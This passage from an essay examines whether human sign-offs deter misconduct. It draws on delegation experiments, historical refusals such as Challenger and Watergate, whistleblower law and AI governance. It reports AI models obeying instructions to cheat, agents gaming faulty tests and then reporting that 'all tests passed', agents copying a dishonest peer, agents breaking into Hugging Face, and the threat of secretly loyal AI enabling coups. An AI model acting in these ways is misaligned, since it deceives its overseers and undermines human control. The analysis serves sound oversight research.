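A manager who wants something dishonest done often has to ask a subordinate, who may refuse. This makes the subordinate an informal checkpoint, which AI agents can remove. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

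In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent per point for whatever they reported. Lying on every roll was worth about 25 cents on average. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a machine to do it. The researchers varied how they gave the instructions:

| How people gave their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
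| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

Nobody could check an individual roll, so *D* was zero. The deterrence condition therefore predicts that everyone would lie, yet 95% of those who reported for themselves told the truth. The stakes were tiny, but the result suggests that the condition should include a moral cost *M*, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest:

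*G* < *DS* + *M*.

Turning a dial towards profit lets people cheat without saying so, which seems to reduce *M*. A sign-off could raise it by making the user state exactly what the agent should do. The experiments did not test such a sign-off, but the gap between 15% and 75% honesty suggests that a specific instruction could discourage some cheating even if nobody reads it. A generic "approve" button on an agent's plan to increase profit would probably discourage much less.

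The researchers then let 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for AI models, and recruited 975 people to act as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. People didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment about paying tax, participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 83% of income and human agents to declare 85%. One participant's instruction, quoted in Scientific American, read "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

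Human and AI agents differed more when someone told them to cheat as much as possible. Human agents obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though they earned more by complying. AI models obeyed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Warnings in the models' instructions helped, but a general reminder about fairness was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's message. A company would have to write such a ban for every task and know in advance how its users might cheat.

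### Newer models

Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models from 2023 and 2024 that are now several generations old. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested a related but much more serious request on a wider range of models. In the scenario, which was run ten times per model, a chief executive told the AI to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. GPT-4.1 complied every time, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking complied half the time, mostly after reasoning openly about the crime.

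Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it had followed 98% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task. A model that refuses to cover up violence may still help someone cheat for a few cents, so an employer can't infer from good results on serious crimes whether the model would pad an expense claim.

Results about "AI models" can also go out of date within months, because behaviour can change from one version to the next. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Nobody told them to cheat, but they did in 64% of 2,640 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, cheated 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September, never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol in the same month, and their rates were 57% and zero. These models cheated on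 their own initiative, which differs from obeying a dishonest order.

The best new models may therefore restore some of the resistance that human subordinates used to provide. But if one model refuses, a wrongdoer with access to others can try those, as Utah's officers did with judges. An employer can limit this by controlling which models its staff use, but not if an employee can paste the same request into a different model at home.

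### When the second person joins in

Banks and public offices often apply the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve a sensitive decision. If one official in ten would take a bribe, there is a one in a hundred chance that two officials chosen at random would both take one. This assumes the second official's honesty doesn't depend on the first's, which experiments give reason to doubt.

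In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schikora replaced the single official in a standard laboratory bribery game with two who had to decide together. Corrupt behaviour increased. The pairs' messages showed that the wish for personal profit played a crucial part in their joint decisions.

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found a similar effect in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). One player rolled a die in private and reported a number. A second player saw the report, then rolled and reported in the same way. Both earned money only if the numbers matched, and higher matches paid more. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time. The pairs reported matches about 82% of the time, 48% more often than people who rolled and reported alone. They lied less when the two players no longer benefited equally.

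Neither experiment closely resembles a real approval. The stakes were small, nobody could lose a job, and Weisel and Shalvi's second player wasn't there to check the first. But the experiments suggest how a second signer can reduce *M*. Each signer can feel loyal to the other instead of dishonest, and can think of the decision as partly the other's. A second signer who shares the first signer's bonus is therefore a weak safeguard, even if both read carefully. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the deal, and whom the requester didn't choose, is a better safeguard.

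AI agents in teams can influence one another too, though this depends heavily on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested 420 teams in which a peer agent stayed silent, posted an honest message or posted one in favour of cheating. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with the silent peer, 45% with the honest one and 98% with the dishonest one. Across all seven models, the rates were much closer, at 63%, 56% and 66%. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the team chat, so the honest peer could not influence it.

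How a warning is delivered may also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an honest agent's warning reduced cheating when it appeared in the team chat, but a note in the shared record did not. A company that adds a second AI agent as a reviewer should therefore test whether the first agent reads and responds to the reviewer's comments, and whether the reviewer starts to copy the agent it is checking.

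### What happens when someone does check

Field evidence on audits is more encouraging than the laboratory evidence on second signers. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Before construction began, some villages learned that government auditors would definitely check their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%.

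The threat of an audit clearly deterred some theft, but most of it continued even though an audit was certain. An audit doesn't always lead to punishment, and auditors who examine receipts may not notice that a road contains too little rock. Project officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which suggests some switched to a form of favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish.

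Brazil has audited towns chosen by public lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan, in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), estimated that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mainly because officials came to expect legal consequences. As in Indonesia, audits reduced corruption but came nowhere near eliminating it.

A hospital trial found a much larger effect on a simpler kind of misuse. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022) followed 444 employees of an American medical centre who had opened patient records without a proper reason. About half received an email warning soon afterwards. Of those warned, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of the rest. Most snooping employees probably gain little beyond satisfying their curiosity, so a small threat is enough to deter them. The email also showed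 them that the hospital had noticed what they did, which is more convincing than a general statement that it monitors access.

These audits worked because someone examined what people had done and could respond. Most empty sign-offs lack that kind of review. None of the audits depended on a second person approving the act beforehand. De Figueiredo and colleagues similarly propose occasional random audits of the warrant applications that officers write and judges approve. An officer who waited for a lenient judge would still risk having a stricter reader see the affidavit later.

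### Deterring the user or the agent

It is less clear that checks deter AI agents. *CheatBench* (2026) found that telling agents not to cheat can greatly reduce cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty didn't cheat less than the others, though a person who suspected a trap would normally be more careful.

Human approvers also can't count on the agent to reveal what it did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradiction in all but two attempts. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of those cases. An agent that cheated could still report that all tests had passed, which was narrowly true, and a user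 who approved the work based on that report would have had no reason to object.

The person to deter from deliberate misuse is usually the user who gives the instructions. The user's own click does little to deter them, but a sign-off that records a specific instruction can help if somebody else examines it. The company in the earlier example could read only one record in ten, picked at random, which raised detection from 5% to 6%. Suppose it instead uses an automated filter to pick the most suspicious tenth, and these records include 60% of the thefts. The sign-off then adds six percentage points instead of one, which raises detection to 11% and the expected penalty to 110,000, so the employee no longer profits from selling the data. Employees who learn what the filter looks for can disguise their requests, so the company should still pick some of the records at random.

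## Occasions to refuse, dissent or report

A person who has to approve something may already know it is dangerous or unlawful. An engineer may have heard about a failed test over lunch, and an official may recognise an unlawful order as soon as someone gives it. If there is no checkpoint, they can stay silent without ever deciding to. A sign-off makes them choose between approving and objecting, so it can reduce risk even when the review itself would have found nothing.

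### Three ways to object

Refusing to sign stops the process until somebody else approves it. Signing with a recorded objection lets the process continue, but whoever decides next can see that a named person disagreed. Reporting outside the chain of command takes the concern to people who don't depend on the approval, such as a regulator, a court or a newspaper. Outside reporting is often the most damaging of the three for the person who does it, but it can still work after a refusal has failed.

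For a checkpoint to prevent harm in any of these ways, four things have to be true:

1. The person knows about the danger, from the checkpoint or from elsewhere.
2. The person can object at a cost they are willing to bear.
3. The objection reaches someone who can act on it, and changes what they do.
4. Whoever wants the approval can't simply get it from somebody else.

To estimate how often a signer's objection would stop a dangerous act, multiply the chances of each step. Suppose that half of signers would know about the danger, 40% of those would object, half of the objections would be effective, and the organisation would fail to find a replacement 20% of the time. Objections would then stop 2% of dangerous acts. If each act would do 100 million in harm, the checkpoint would prevent an expected 2 million in harm per act, or 4 million if the organisation failed to find a replacement 40%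 of the time.

The fourth condition depends on how many people have to cooperate. Let *r* be the chance that any one person refuses. If any one of *n* people can give the approval, they block it only if all of them refuse, which has probability *r*ⁿ. With three people who each refuse 70% of the time, that is 34%. If all *n* people have to take part and nobody can replace them, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 50 people who each refuse 5% of the time, that is 92%. A few brave people in interchangeable jobs may therefore stop less than many ordinary people in necessary ones. Both formulas assume that people decide independently, but one refusal can encourage others, and a leader can fill the important jobs with loyalists.

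### The engineer who would not sign for Challenger

Allan McDonald directed the solid rocket motor project at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster motors. On January 27, 1986, the day before Challenger was due to fly, he was representing the company at the Kennedy Space Center. A colleague in Utah called him about the forecast. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the motors' joints. McDonald asked for a conference call with NASA.

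He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) about the call. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on its coldest earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, so the company could have stopped the launch. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour to talk with their engineers, then recommended launching.

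Hardy wanted a signed, written recommendation. McDonald refused to sign it and said it would have to come from the plant in Utah. His supervisor, Joe Kilminster, signed it and faxed it to Florida before midnight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

McDonald's refusal changed nothing that night, because Kilminster outranked him and normally signed the company's flight documents. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA, testified that he didn't know anyone had asked McDonald to sign. McDonald said he wasn't sure what the normal procedure was, and that his supervisor had not overruled him. He chose not to sign because he thought the engineers with the data should decide. Thirty years later, in an interview that KPBS (2021) recounts, he called the refusal "the smartest decision I ever made in my lifetime". The interview presents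 signing as his job, which makes the refusal sound more like a veto than it does in his testimony.

His objection also did not reach the people who could have used it. After the call, McDonald gave Mulloy and another NASA manager three reasons to cancel: the cold seals, rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters, and ice on the launch pad. They said they would pass these on. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Mulloy then called the shuttle programme's manager about the seas but did not mention the argument over the seals. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

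The signature made the objection easier to ignore. William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, knew before the launch that some people at Thiokol had recommended waiting. He told the commission that he didn't pass this on because he had seen the document Kilminster signed. The launch director testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the dispute.

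The way NASA asked for agreement also made it harder to object. McDonald was used to proving that his hardware was ready, but that night he felt that Thiokol had to prove it wasn't. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued hardest against the launch, testified that nobody had polled him. He might have objected if he had been asked to say "yes" or "no" himself.

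McDonald's outside report achieved more. At a closed hearing two weeks after the accident, he heard a NASA official give an account that he later called, in a GPB interview, "about as deceiving as anything I ever heard". He raised his hand and told the commission that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. The commission then questioned everyone involved and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Investigators would probably have found the faulty seal without him but might have taken much longer to learn that engineers had warned about it.

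The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* reports that McDonald and Boisjoly no longer dealt directly with NASA. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," McDonald said. A Thiokol vice president denied that the company had demoted anyone. After members of Congress objected to how Thiokol had treated the two men, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. NASA's redesigned joint flew for the rest of the programme with no sign of sealing problems, according to Owen's *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights*.

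### Two "no-go" votes in 2006

Twenty years later, two senior NASA officials objected to a shuttle launch on the approval form itself. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, were worried about STS-121, the shuttle Discovery's planned flight to the International Space Station. Foam from the fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and engineers thought more could break off around some brackets on Discovery's tank. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reports that both men crossed out "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote that they were "no go". They added that they would not appeal, because the astronauts could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

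NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He told reporters that "advisors advise" but the administrator has to decide, according to SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

The objections didn't stop the launch, but O'Connor had wanted only to send the decision to the top of the agency. He explains in Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006) that the risk was too high for the shuttle programme to accept by itself. Griffin attended the 2006 review, heard the arguments and accepted the risk himself, whereas in 1986 the most senior officials never heard the engineers' objection. O'Connor and Scolese said in a joint statement from NASA (2006) that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

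The safe landing is weak evidence about who was right. The engineers' rating meant that catastrophic damage was probable over about 100 flights. If the risk is 1% per flight, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 flights is 63%, but any single flight has a 99% chance of avoiding one. Griffin doubted the rating because the foam around these brackets had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights. But at a risk of 1% per flight, the chance of such a record would still be about 32%.

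It is also hard to credit the two votes with the redesign that followed, because the shuttle programme's manager, Wayne Hale, said at the briefing where NASA announced the launch date that he had already set a team to work on a new design. Owen reports that NASA later redesigned the foam around the brackets and made other changes, which together cut the impact energy of observed debris about a hundredfold.

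O'Connor and Scolese kept their jobs, and Scolese later served as NASA's acting administrator. It probably helped that other engineering groups also considered the risk unacceptable, as NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports. It probably also helped that NASA had changed since the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that safety staff had not been deeply engaged in reviews before Columbia's last flight. Hale said that people who didn't understand why it was safe to fly used to say so in the hall after the meeting.

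### Three officials and one order

On Saturday, October 20, 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, who had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson refused and resigned because he had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for extraordinary improprieties. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening, and the press called the events the Saturday Night Massacre.

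Richardson, Ruckelshaus and Bork didn't need a careful review to understand the order, and the first two were willing to give up their jobs. They failed to stop the dismissal because Nixon needed only one of the three to comply. Bork believed the president had the authority to give the order, and he later said that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had urged him to stay so that the Justice Department would not lose all its leaders.

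The refusals did much more good over the following months. Unlike McDonald's refusal, they became public within hours. Hundreds of thousands of people sent telegrams to Washington, and members of the House of Representatives introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. Three days after the dismissal, Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings that Cox had wanted. Bork appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, with stronger protection against dismissal, and a federal judge ruled in November that Cox's dismissal had been illegal. Jaworski pursued further recordings to the Supreme Court. In July 1974, the court ordered Nixon to surrender them, and he resigned two weeks later.

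Dismissing Cox would have caused an uproar even if Richardson had complied, so the two resignations don't explain everything that followed. But they made it much harder for Nixon to present the dismissal as routine, because the two officials with the most direct authority over Cox had given up their careers in the department rather than carry it out.

### When the signer is wrong

Kim Davis was the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky. In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Davis objected on religious grounds to issuing licences that carried her name, so she stopped her office from issuing marriage licences to anyone. In August, a federal judge ordered her to resume. She refused, and on September 3 he jailed her for contempt of court. Her deputies began issuing licences the next day, and the judge released her after five days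 on condition that she did not interfere with them.

For two months, Davis's refusal met all four conditions better than McDonald's had. She knew what she was refusing and accepted the consequences, her refusal stopped the county from issuing any marriage licences, and nobody could quickly replace an elected official. But it denied couples a constitutional right. A refusal blocks a lawful act as effectively as a wrongful one, so the value of the power to refuse depends on how often each occurs.

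Let *p* again be the share of faulty items, *c* the catch rate, *f* the share of sound items refused and *H* the harm from a faulty item. If refusing a sound item costs *C*, the average net benefit per item is

*pcH* − (1 − *p*)*fC*.

Suppose one rocket launch in 100 is dangerous, a signer stops half of the dangerous ones, and each disaster costs 3 billion. These refusals save an average of 15 million per launch. If the signer also delays 10% of the safe launches, at a cost of 1 million each, the delays add only about 100,000 per launch. A clerk issuing marriage licences checks a few simple legal requirements, and very few applications could do serious harm, so *p* and *H* are tiny and a broad power to refuse does far more harm than good.

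Davis and Richardson both refused on grounds of conscience, but courts found that Davis had broken the law and that Cox's dismissal, which Richardson had refused to carry out, was illegal. A refusal's sincerity therefore doesn't show whether it is right. Replacing the signer let Nixon carry out an illegal dismissal when Bork agreed to act, but it restored a legal right when Davis's deputies agreed. These cases suggest that a refusal should stop the process only until someone independent has ruled on it, and that another person should be able to sign if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

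In 2016, Kentucky stopped requiring the clerk's name on its marriage form. A clerk with Davis's beliefs could then let a marriage go ahead without endorsing it. Davis was still liable for her refusals, and in 2023 a jury awarded $100,000 in damages to one of the couples she had turned away.

### What makes people speak up

Cases like these involve unusual people, so they don't show how often an ordinary signer would object. The closest evidence comes from experiments on whistleblowing, in which people decide whether to report misconduct.

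Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, in *The incentives matrix* (2010), surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. They described illegal conduct at work and varied whether the law offered a reward for reporting it, protected employees from retaliation, imposed a duty to report, or made them liable for failing to report. In some cases, a monetary reward reduced employees' willingness to report. Money seemed unnecessary or even harmful when people already found the misconduct seriously wrong, but it could be decisive when they didn't. The survey measured what people said they would do, and they would probably report less often if their own jobs and income were at risk.

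Laboratory experiments with real money have found mixed effects of rewards on reporting misconduct. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards significantly increased reporting and did little to weaken people's other motives. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which, in certain contexts, people reported less under a reward programme than when offered no reward. Duties to report look more promising for sign-offs, because a checkpoint can easily impose one. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that even a simple command to report misconduct made people more likely to do so.

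A field experiment suggests that people also care whether their report will have any effect. Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Some heard about penalties that absent colleagues might face, and others received a guarantee that their reports would not reach the government. Fiorin also paid some employees for reporting an absence.

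| | Reported an absence without payment | Reported an absence with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Report could lead to penalties | 15% | 10% |
| Report would not reach the government | 6% | 12% |

Without payment, people were more than twice as likely to report an absence when doing so could have consequences. When reports could have consequences, payment made people less likely to report, apparently because they disliked taking money for harming a colleague. Even in the condition with the most reporting, only 15% reported anything, though some of the others may have had no absence to report.

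A reporting system can be worse than none if misconduct is punished only weakly. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested a company reporting system in the laboratory, with the mild and hesitant punishment that fraud surveys suggest is usual in practice. Almost nobody reported misconduct, and it was more common than without the system.

None of these experiments tested a sign-off, but they suggest that each signer should be asked directly, "Do you know of any unresolved safety concern?", and that someone should visibly act on the answers. People could learn to stop commenting if nobody reads their comments.

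### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI drew public attention to the risk of speaking to outsiders. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

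The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

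It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has hired, and someone can break such a rule while sincerely trying to improve safety. But OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't check its account. They also can't check whether the researchers left anything out when describing their work.

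The dismissals matter for sign-offs, although nobody had asked the three researchers to approve a model, because the remaining staff now have to guess what would happen to them if they objected. The researchers addressed their open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their worry that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, the harm would occur even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. The company could reduce it by telling staff precisely what they may share with an outside evaluator, and by letting someone independent review the case.

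### Legal protection for people who report

Laws can make it safer to object. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes protections for staff at frontier AI developers. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the EU AI Act from August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
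|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in the areas covered | Violations of federal law involving AI, serious public dangers and security vulnerabilities |
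| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |

SB 53 has two limits that matter for sign-offs. It mainly protects people who work on the most serious risks, so a programmer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so an employee who warns METR may have less protection than one who warns the attorney general.

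The law is stronger on proof. A company can nearly always claim it punished someone for breaking a confidentiality rule rather than for raising a concern. Under SB 53, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. The EU directive also shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

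Many safety commitments are only company policies. *Whistleblowing in the Compliance Era* describes a gap in American legal protection for employees who report problems related to internal policies and compliance programmes. SB 53 closes part of this gap for AI by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who reports that the company ignored its framework is therefore reporting a violation of the law.

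No such law protects an objector from every consequence. McDonald kept his job but lost his staff, and a court case can take years even if the employee wins. Legal protection also can't help people who don't know that anything is wrong, and someone who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day usually doesn't know.

### Staff who would never refuse

Refusals matter most when a leader tries to seize or abuse power. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to draft the orders, soldiers to enforce them and technicians to keep communications running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Units they were counting on, including the KGB's Alpha group, did not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

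Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. They identify three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, systems with hard-to-detect secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

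The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If a coup needs 50 people who each have a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 92% chance that at least one refuses. If AI does the work of 48 of them and always obeys, the chance falls to just under 10%. The leader can also choose the remaining two for their loyalty.

One reply is that this will take longer than the argument suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt powerful technology slowly, because they have to change how they work and learn to trust it. An army would probably be slower still to hand control of its weapons to AI. Slow adoption gives societies time to respond, but it doesn't help much if one government or company moves faster than the rest.

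Sceptics can also point out that human refusal has a poor record. Soldiers and officials have carried out many terrible orders, and Nixon found a willing official on his third attempt. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents obeyed a quarter or more of the instructions to cheat. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened official. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend that developers build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that auditors check for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems.

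That remedy has critics, particularly among people who worry about AI systems escaping human control. An AI that disobeys its operators whenever it judges an order illegitimate is harder to correct if its judgement is bad. It could also repeat Davis's mistake on a much larger scale, because thousands of copies of the same model might all refuse the same lawful order at once. And a leader who controls a model's training could train it not to refuse, which is harder to do with 50 people with different upbringings and beliefs.

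Human sign-offs could keep some people necessary even when AI does most of the work. For example, a law might require several officials from different institutions to approve any domestic use of military AI. They could recognise an order to arrest the opposition without checking every action, but they would need to see the order as a whole. If an AI system splits a coup into 10,000 small tasks and asks each official to approve a fuel delivery or a duty roster change, none of them has an occasion to refuse the coup itself.

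## False assurance and what it costs

When officials approve the fuel deliveries for a coup one at a time, their signatures can make it look as though people reviewed the plan. This is false assurance, which means having more confidence in a checkpoint than it deserves. The harm it does is the *F* in the inequality for checkpoints as a whole. If *F* is large enough, a sign-off can do more harm than good even when it leaves a useful record and identifies the right person.

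### How an empty check adds risk

False assurance takes four forms, depending on who relies on the checkpoint. Outsiders may accept a system they would otherwise resist. Operators may take more risks. Managers may drop other safeguards or never build them. Courts or regulators may defer to the human reviewer's approval.

Trust in human reviewers can make a bad purchase look good. Suppose a city is considering an algorithm that saves 200 per case but makes a harmful error in 5% of cases. Each error costs 10,000, so errors cost an average of 500 per case, and the city should reject the algorithm. But if officials believe that human reviewers will catch 80% of the errors, they expect errors to cost only 100 per case, so they buy it. If the reviewers actually catch 14%, errors cost 430 per case and the city loses 230 per case. Although the reviewers catch some errors, the city would have been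 better off without them because it would have rejected the algorithm.

A small increase in risk-taking can cancel out a weak check. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of dangerous actions but the number of attempts rises by more than *c*/(1 − *c*), more dangerous actions get through than with no reviewer. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a rise of about 16% is enough. An engineer who gives an agent slightly riskier jobs because "I approve everything it does" could cause that increase without noticing. With a check that catches 89%, there would have to be about nine times as many dangerous attempts.

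False assurance can do even more harm if it leads a company to drop another safeguard. In Anthropic's test, adding human sign-off to the automated check would have stopped only 6 more dangerous commands than the check alone, while replacing the check with human sign-off would have stopped 794 fewer. If the chance that sign-off leads the company to skip the automated check is more than about 1 in 133, then on average sign-off lets more dangerous commands through than it stops.

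Deference differs from the other forms because nobody has to be fooled. A legal rule can protect a decision because someone signed it, even if everyone involved knows that the signer barely looked at it.

### Ben Green's argument

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the most developed argument that false assurance happens in practice. It surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word.

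The table sets out Green's premises and how far the five benefits other than catching errors answer them.

| Green's premise | Do the other benefits answer it? |
|---|---|
| Governments permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions. | No |
| The person is there to correct errors and bias, and to allow for individual circumstances. | Partly, because a person can also cause delay, leave a record or refuse an unlawful order. |
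| People can't reliably do that job. | No. The case for the other benefits starts from this premise. |
| Policymakers and the public assume that people can, so they scrutinise the algorithm less. | No, unless someone reads the records and publishes what they reveal. |
| Blame for harm falls on frontline staff instead of agency leaders and vendors. | Only if the person named had authority over the system. |

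Green concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight to protect people from algorithms, and should instead have to justify each algorithm publicly before adopting it.

The premise that people can't do the job has the most evidence. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. But Green also cites staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and managed to override many of their algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore supports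 the weaker claim that people can't do the job reliably.

There is less evidence that oversight reduces people's scrutiny of algorithms. Green mostly shows officials and courts offering oversight as a reason to accept them. Allegheny County, for example, said its algorithm had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they exercised discretion in sentencing. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have asked harder questions about its accuracy. These cases don't show how many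 algorithms governments would have rejected without the promise of oversight.

Green's main example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. All three companies that supplied parts of the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved some of the blame, but was also in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system. Green adds that oversight would shift blame away from leaders even if the reviewers were good at catching errors.

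The other benefits are therefore consistent with most of Green's premises, but they weaken his conclusion, because a government has to weigh them against the false assurance. To do that, it needs some idea of how large each is.

### What a judge's signature protects

Deference is easiest to see in American warrant law. Police normally need to show a judge probable cause before they search a home, and a court can punish an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from the trial. In *United States v. Leon*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court case, police in Burbank, California, applied to search three homes and several cars in a drug investigation. Several deputy district attorneys reviewed the application, and a state judge signed the warrant. A federal court later found that the application they had all let through did not establish probable cause.

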